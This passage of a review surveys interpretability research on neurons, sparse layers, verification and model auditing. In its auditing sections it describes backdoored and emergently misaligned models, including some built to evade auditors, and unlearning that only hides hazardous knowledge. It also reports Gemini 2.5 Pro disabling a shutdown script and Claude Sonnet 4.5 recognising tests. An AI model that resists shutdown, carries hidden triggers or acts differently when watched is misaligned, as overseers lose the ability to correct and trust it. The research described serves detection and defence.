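A small exploratory study, *do we need sparsity afterall*, describes most MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B as dense and polysemantic, though it found a few influential ones that were readable. The study describes its results as highly experimental, so they don't refute the larger studies, but they suggest that whether neurons are sparse and readable may depend on the model and on which neurons are examined.

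#### Sorting by the router

A neuron in a mixture-of-experts model receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. If those tokens are all closing brackets, every neuron in the expert will look like a bracket detector. inneratom-ai tested how much of the apparent selectivity comes from this sorting. In two mixture-of-experts models, they grouped the tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of by the router's choices. The neurons looked almost as selective within those groups.

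Much of the selectivity in those two models therefore came from narrowing down the tokens before measuring the neurons. inneratom-ai haven't run this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. Its router's choice depends much less on which token it receives, so the result might differ. Sorting also can't account for Cammarata's estimate, since Qwen3-32B is dense and has no router. inneratom-ai plan to test that estimate with a separate labelling study.

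#### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so the neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still do the same thing each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore examines what neurons contribute as well as what activates them.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely, but an automatically written description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

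In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower finding than "99% of neurons have one meaning". The John neuron adds one concept at a time, but seeing that it is active doesn't tell you whether the text is about passwords or the Bible. That ambiguity would matter if an engineer used the neuron to detect harmful text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests other neurons for that use and for audits.

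Shone and Dunlap interpret output vectors with the J-lens, a tool that averages over many positions in text to estimate which words a change in the residual stream would eventually make more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, warn that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. This could make a neuron with two effects appear to have one, or the reverse.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers to see whether their effects changed. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. If this holds generally, engineers could describe neurons throughout much of a model with one vocabulary, which would make long circuits much easier to follow.

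#### Would a random network look readable too?

People are good at finding patterns, so a convincing description needs a control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that several methods for explaining neural networks also give plausible results for networks with random weights.

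Bricken and colleagues ran a control of this kind in 2023, training an autoencoder on the small model after shuffling its weights. Many of the new features responded to a single token, such as "file". These features look readable, but they come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. The researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. An estimate that 90% of neurons have a single function needs a similar comparison, in which the same raters apply the same standard to a shuffled model.

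The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Tigges and colleagues used, since interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour that nobody expected. The post suggests testing neurons on gibberish, strange tokens that make models misbehave, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

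The evidence that neurons have nameable roles is therefore best for strong activations in ordinary text. Several groups have produced it, using more than one kind of test, and it is far better than it was in 2023. Assessors can't yet use it to judge whether the same names are accurate on the rare inputs that worry safety engineers most.

### Do the roles add up to an explanation?

Arora and colleagues give the best example of neurons working together. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To answer "Austin", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Their method found 257 important neurons. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital.

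They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen number to strengthen, weaken or reverse them. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, usually in a way that fitted the descriptions. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the activations of the sixth group, for the general idea of a state, did not affect the top answer.

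On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting just one neuron in the group for capitals changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This is good evidence that the neuron takes part in the second step of the reasoning.

But the explanation covers only 23 of the 257 neurons that passed the threshold for importance, and the researchers chose those 23 because their descriptions made sense. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand before tracing the circuits. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

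Facts also seem to depend on several neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented related concepts. An engineer might therefore be able to read how a model recalls that Austin is the capital of Texas, but couldn't assume that disabling one clearly labelled neuron would stop the model from recalling it.

Neurons may not be the best units for a full explanation, either. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* proposes that a good unit should explain a model's activity accurately and keep the same meaning in different text. It finds that neither neurons nor autoencoder features fully meet both requirements, and presents a way to find better units in Gemma and Llama models. Using those units would give up one of the main attractions of neurons, which is that they can be identified without another round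 of analysis.

Complex behaviour is harder to explain than recalling a capital. If a prompt gives a series of moves from an unfamiliar game and asks for the next one, labels such as "Colorado" or "closing bracket" explain little about how a model works out the rules. testingthewaters proposes that, in such cases, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by just reading the prompt.

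Bricken and colleagues suggested a way to measure how well the descriptions of a layer's features together explain the layer. Researchers would replace all of the layer's activations with ones predicted from the descriptions and see how well the model still worked. In 2023, they estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

Tigges and colleagues have now simulated neurons from their descriptions, but the 73% recovery is of the damage caused by ablating a single neuron. Small errors built up in the full sparse decomposition of GPT-2, and they could also build up if thousands of neurons were simulated together. Successfully simulating that many neurons together would be much stronger evidence that the descriptions explain the model than a high score for each neuron alone.

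## Using sparse and modular structure to debug, verify and audit

Engineers can use a network's structure without fully explaining how the network works. They may only want to find the cause of an error, prove that one kind of failure cannot happen, or check whether someone has tampered with a model. Researchers have tried using sparse structure for each of these tasks, and the results are easier to judge than a claim that a network is "understood".

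### Debugging through a sparse last layer

The approach that needs the least computation makes only one layer sparse. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) treated a trained network as two parts. The earlier layers turn an image or text into a list of activations, which they call deep features. The last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these features. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 2,048 deep features and 1,000 classes, this layer has about two million weights.

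Wong and colleagues kept the features and fitted a new last layer with the elastic net, a standard statistical method. In its simplest form, for predicting a number, it minimises

(1/2N)‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ[½(1 − α)‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁]

where X holds the features of N examples, y holds the right answers, β the weights and β₀ a constant. The last term adds up the sizes of the weights and pushes the less useful ones to exactly zero. The squared term before it helps when several features tend to be active together, because it shares the weight among them instead of picking one almost arbitrarily. The number α sets the balance between these two terms, and λ sets their overall strength.

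The researchers fitted a series of layers, from one penalised so heavily that every weight was zero to one that was fully dense. They chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. For ResNet-50 this took hours on a single GPU, and each class had 20 to 30 features.

The table shows how accurate the dense and sparse layers were with all their features, with only the most heavily weighted ones (ten for images, five for text), and with only the rest.

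| Task | Last layer | All features | Top features only | Top features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet photographs | Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
| Ten kinds of place | Dense | 83.3% | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Ten kinds of place | Sparse | 77.4% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Dense | 91.5% | 53.1% | 91.3% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | Sparse | 90.4% | 90.4% | 50.9% |

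Accuracy fell only slightly except on places, where it fell by almost six percentage points. The sentiment rows show why a list of a dense layer's most important features can mislead. On their own, the layer's top five features were barely better than guessing, and the layer did just as well without them, so studying those five would have revealed almost nothing about how it reached its decisions.

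#### Could people predict what the model would do?

Wong and colleagues then tested whether the sparse layer helped people predict the model's choices. They showed online workers pictures of five features the model used for one unnamed class, along with the weights, and asked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. The workers were right 63% of the time for the sparse layer and 36% for the dense one, when guessing would give 33%. The advantage held whether or not the correct photograph belonged to the class, so the workers were predicting the model's choices and not just recognising objects.

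Setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's mistakes. In a separate test of these mistakes, workers saw each photograph with two feature pictures, one for the class the model had chosen and one for the correct class, again without names. About 71% of the time they judged that the wrong class's feature was present in the photograph, and 60% of the time they thought it matched the photograph better. When the researchers substituted a random feature, the figures fell to 17% and 11%.

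People could therefore often see what had misled the model, but only after it had made the mistake. The study came closest to predicting errors when the researchers edited photographs to include misleading patterns that workers had already identified. Adding a chain-link fence made the sparse model classify photographs of other things as ballplayers, and adding water made it classify them as snorkels.

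The most useful finding concerned a language model that flags toxic comments. An earlier version had treated mentions of religion, nationality and sexuality as signs of toxicity, and its developers had retrained it to remove the bias. A sparse last layer revealed that the retrained model used the same words as evidence that a comment was not toxic. Adding "christianity" to the end of a toxic comment changed the sparse model's prediction to non-toxic 74% of the time. The same addition changed the original dense model's prediction 62% of the time, but the bias was much harder to see from that model's last layer.

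That last figure matters because fitting a new layer creates a slightly different model. A fault in the sparse model may not exist in the dense one, so an engineer who plans to deploy the dense model has to test for the fault there. This test takes little effort once someone knows what to look for.

The method explains only the last step of the computation. A dense network with millions of weights still computes each deep feature, so if a "water" feature responds to a wet road, the last layer cannot show why. Pictures of ordinary networks' features are also often hard to interpret, so the researchers took most of their published examples from networks trained to resist small adversarial changes.

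### Process models trained a hundred times

An industrial process may have only a dozen or so measured variables, so a whole network can be small enough to read. Lundby, Rasheed and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse deep neural networks for modeling aluminum electrolysis dynamics*, modelled the cells that produce aluminium. In these cells, an electric current separates the metal from alumina (aluminium oxide) dissolved in molten cryolite. Operators measure the cells only occasionally, so a model has to forecast many steps ahead without correction.

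The networks took 13 inputs. Eight described the state of the cell, such as the bath temperature and the mass of alumina, and five were operator controls, such as the current and the alumina feed. The networks predicted how fast each of the eight states was changing. Training minimized the prediction error plus a penalty on the sizes of the weights, like the elastic net's last term. The penalty removed about 93% of the weights and shrank a typical network from 41 hidden neurons to 18.

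All the data came from a simulator whose equations the researchers had written down, so they could check each network against those equations. Nobody can do this with a network that classifies photographs. The researchers also trained 100 networks from different random starting weights to see whether the same structure appeared each time.

| Quantity whose change is predicted | Share of networks with the most common structure | Errors in that structure |
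|---|---|---|
| Mass of alumina | 97% | Leaves out the current |
| Mass of metal | 98% | Leaves out the current |
| Mass of the side ledge (frozen bath on the cell's sides) | 63% | Includes the wall temperature and alumina feed; leaves out the ledge temperature |
| Bath temperature | 57% | Includes the wall temperature and alumina feed; leaves out the ledge temperature |
| Ledge temperature | 63% | Includes the alumina feed |

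The structure was far more stable than the wiring of Liu and colleagues' modular networks, but the same errors often recurred across networks. All 100 networks used the wall temperature to predict the side ledge's mass, although it is not in the simulator's equation, and only 22 used the ledge temperature, which is. The two temperatures rise and fall together, so either one helps the prediction. Most networks also predicted the amount of metal without using the current that produces it, probably because variations in the current had too small an effect in the data.

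The alumina feed seems to have been included because the samples were too far apart. The simulator took four smaller steps between samples, so the feed could change the bath and the bath could change the ledge before the next sample. The feed therefore appeared in the data to affect the ledge directly. More frequent sampling might have fixed this.

Most of the common structures were also too simple. Many had a single neuron in each hidden layer, or chains of neurons that did not connect before the output. Over the range the researchers considered, such a network computes a linear function, but the real equations for the ledge and the temperatures are nonlinear.

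Retraining cannot show by itself that a structure is right, because a misleading pattern in the data will affect every retrained copy. An engineer who knows the process can spot that metal production ought to depend on current, but only because the diagram is small enough to read. Lundby and colleagues found the dense networks impossible to analyse in this way.

On long forecasts, the sparse networks drifted slowly away from the true values, while some dense networks suddenly diverged. With 200,000 training examples and forecasts of 200 steps, or 100 minutes, networks with a light penalty had half the typical error of dense ones, while those with the heaviest penalty had about seven times the error. An engineer may have to give up short-term accuracy to get the simplest diagram.

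### Proving a property case by case

Structure can also help a computer check a network, even if no person reads it. A formal verifier proves that a statement is true for every input in a stated range. If a network recommends altitudes for an aircraft, a test shows that its answer is safe for one combination of weight and weather, while a proof could show that it never exceeds the aircraft's limit anywhere in the range.

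ReLU neurons make such proofs difficult because each one can be either on or off. A small network with two such neurons shows how a verifier deals with this:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose engineers need to know that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 3. A quick estimate takes each neuron separately. The first is at most 3 and the second is at least 0, so y is at most 3. That is true but too loose to prove the claim, so the verifier splits the problem by whether each neuron is on or off:

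| First neuron | Second neuron | Values of x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x, which is at most 1 |
| On | On | 1 to 3 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| Off | On | None | Cannot happen |

In each case the network is a linear formula, and standard methods quickly find its largest value. The claim holds in every case, so it holds for the whole range.

If the engineers had asked only about values of x between 1 and 3, both neurons would always be on and one case would be enough. Neurons that stay on, or stay off, throughout the range are called stable, and the verifier does not have to split on them. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so ten can produce up to 1,024 cases and twenty up to 2²⁰, or about a million. Good verifiers can rule out many cases at once, but large networks can still have too many to check.

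Sparse weights help in two ways. The linear problems have fewer terms, and more neurons are stable. If every input to a neuron can move up or down by ε, the neuron's total can be anywhere in the range

z ± ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where z is the total before any input moves. Take a neuron with z = 1, ε = 0.1 and 100 weights of size 0.2. Its total can move by 0.1 × 100 × 0.2 = 2 either way, so it runs from −1 to 3 and the neuron is unstable. With only ten such weights and the same z, the total runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and the neuron is always on.

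Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) used both effects in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. They trained image classifiers so that a verifier could more easily prove that small changes to an image would not alter its class. Making the weights sparse was enough to make some proofs practical that had previously taken too long. They then added a penalty for unstable neurons:

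−tanh(1 + l × u)

Here l and u are the lowest and highest totals the neuron can have. When l and u have opposite signs, as with −1 and 3, the penalty is about 0.96. When both have the same sign, as with 0.8 and 1.2, it is about −0.96. Training with this penalty made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. Modularity may bring a similar benefit, since Lee and colleagues verified networks faster after splitting them into smaller modules.

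A proof covers even rare inputs that nobody thought to test, provided they fall inside the stated range. Circuit diagrams and lists of neuron descriptions cannot do this. But someone has to state the range in numbers, which is easy for "every pixel within 1% of its value in this photograph" and very hard for "every runway half covered in snow".

A proof also doesn't show that the network learned the right thing. A verifier could quickly prove facts about the linear aluminium networks because they have no cases to split, but these networks leave out the current when modelling metal production. Pushing neurons to be stable makes a network more like these linear ones, so engineers still have to check its accuracy as well as how quickly it can be verified.

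### Auditing language models with their own neurons

An auditor of a language model usually can't state a property to prove, because the aim is to find behaviour that nobody specified. Earlier researchers looked for neurons connected with known safety behaviour. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified "safety neurons" this way and used them to predict harmful output before the model produced it.

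Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether ordinary neurons could perform several safety tasks without further training. They relied on their companion study, which found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. To build a detector for a type of harmful text, an AI agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automatically written descriptions of them, and the words that their output vectors made more likely. The neurons' activations then served as the warning signal.

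These detectors generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that already has thousands of labelled examples is probably better off training a classifier. Neurons are more attractive for a new kind of misuse that nobody has collected examples of yet. Adding one of these neurons' output vectors to the residual stream also steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

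#### Finding what fine-tuning changed

Many companies fine-tune a published model for their own product. Someone could use this step to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Ordinary tests would miss it unless they happened to include the trigger.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had deliberately given hidden faults. Some had backdoors. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Still others showed subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison located neurons behind the new behaviour and helped an auditor discover it, in part from the weights alone.

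This worked because fine-tuning mostly reused functions that the neurons already had. If a neuron's function stays the same, a description written for the original model still applies, and the auditor only has to find out which functions have become more or less important.

The comparison requires a trustworthy original model, because a fault present before fine-tuning would be in both models and would not show up as a difference between them. Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones, because researchers usually create them by briefly training a model on one behaviour.

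Besides comparing neurons, auditors can compare the two models' weights, their activations on ordinary text, or their output probabilities. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes methods that do this without knowing the trigger. It tests such methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, including some designed to evade particular methods. These evasive versions make the test harder and more realistic, since an attacker who knows how auditors work would try to avoid detection. The paper's score ranks the methods against one another but does not show whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor.

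Shone and Dunlap also examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some seemed to work rather like a backdoor, with the hazardous subject triggering worse answers. A developer who reported only the low test scores would give a misleading picture, because the facts were still in the model and someone might find a way to recover them.

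### Partial transparency and false assurance

One objection to inspecting a network module by module is that reviewers may understand only some of the modules, which could be worse than understanding none. A reviewer who has seen nine sensible modules may check the tenth less carefully, or accept fewer tests because the diagram looks reassuring.

Some evidence supports this worry. Clinicians who saw heat maps were still misled by biased models, and Drori's small, readable circuits sometimes followed a rule that the full network did not use. The aluminium networks returned the same wrong inputs a hundred times, which could easily convince someone that those inputs were right.

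The usual reply is that the alternative is to approve the network without seeing inside it. The toxicity model supports this. Its developers had already tried to remove the bias, and inspecting the last layer showed that they had only reversed it, so partial transparency corrected a false assurance.

Both points can be right, because the presence of a fault is easier to confirm than its absence. If a diagram suggests that the word "christianity" will hide a toxic comment, anyone can test this on the full model. If a diagram shows nothing suspicious, there may still be a fault in a part that nobody examined or that the method left out. A developer can therefore safely use a partial explanation to decide what to test next, but has much less reason to use it to cancel tests.

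### Systems that may not reduce to parts

A deeper objection is that large networks may have no simple parts to find. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that these networks are complex systems whose behaviour emerges from a great many interactions, and that a short account of the mechanism may not exist. They recommend starting from larger patterns in a model's activations and working downwards only where that helps, much as meteorologists forecast storms without following individual molecules.

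This argument has some force, because a large dense model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons for a single token. But engineers, unlike meteorologists, can change the system they study. Sparse training exists because its designers did not expect to find simple circuits in a finished dense model. The objection is therefore weaker against a small network built to be readable, such as a process model with 13 inputs, than against a general-purpose chatbot. Its force also depends on how much someone needs to explain. The bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found explains almost nothing about the rest of the model, but it let them correctly predict which lists the model would get wrong.

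The argument remains open for the systems in between, such as a camera network in a car. These are too large to read as they are, and nobody has shown that a weight-sparse version could match their performance.

### Judging methods by results on real tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to almost completely reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should try the simplest method first and measure progress on proxy tasks, concrete problems that stand in for the real goal.

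Their own work on sparse autoencoders was part of the reason. They had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders with few active features could reproduce activations, without knowing what level of accuracy would be useful. Results on practical tasks were then often disappointing. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders were, however, good at discovering things that nobody was looking for.

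Simple methods did well by comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its neurons.

In another case, researchers at Anthropic needed access to the model's internals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted a pattern of activations associated with this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features worked no better than this simpler pattern.

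The DeepMind team also doubts that results from toy models and very small language models, including GPT-2 Small, will carry over to the most capable models. This is a serious criticism of research on sparsity and modularity, much of which uses such small models. It matters less for industrial uses where the deployed network is also small.

Some researchers replied that this way of choosing projects would discourage important discoveries, since nobody can say in advance what a breakthrough will be good for. The team accepts that some of the field should continue with basic research, and says it would welcome a complicated method that verifiably works. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods require the extra work of examining a model's insides but are judged by the same score as methods that don't, so only research that improves the score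 survives, whether or not it leads to understanding.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because the DeepMind team counts a correct prediction about a model's behaviour as a proxy task. By that standard, the bracket-counting circuit and the reversed bias in the toxicity model are both successes. Shone and Dunlap's neuron detectors are a mixed case, since they usually perform worse than trained classifiers when the harm is known but may be useful when an auditor does not yet know what to look for.

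### Use in certified systems

None of these experiments involved a certified safety-critical product. The aluminium networks learned from a simulator and did not control a plant, and the verified classifiers were research models. The altitude adviser from Collins Aerospace came closer to approval, but the case for approving it did not depend on a readable circuit.

Interpretability has helped check commercial language models before release, though through other methods. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was part of a pre-release audit. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the technique from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model translates an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The descriptions revealed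 cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although its answers never mentioned being tested.

Using another trained model to describe the audited network doesn't require that network to be sparse or modular, and the descriptions are much easier to read than a circuit. But the descriptions may contain made-up details, and nobody can trace a sentence in them back to particular weights. The auditors therefore confirmed their findings with independent methods.
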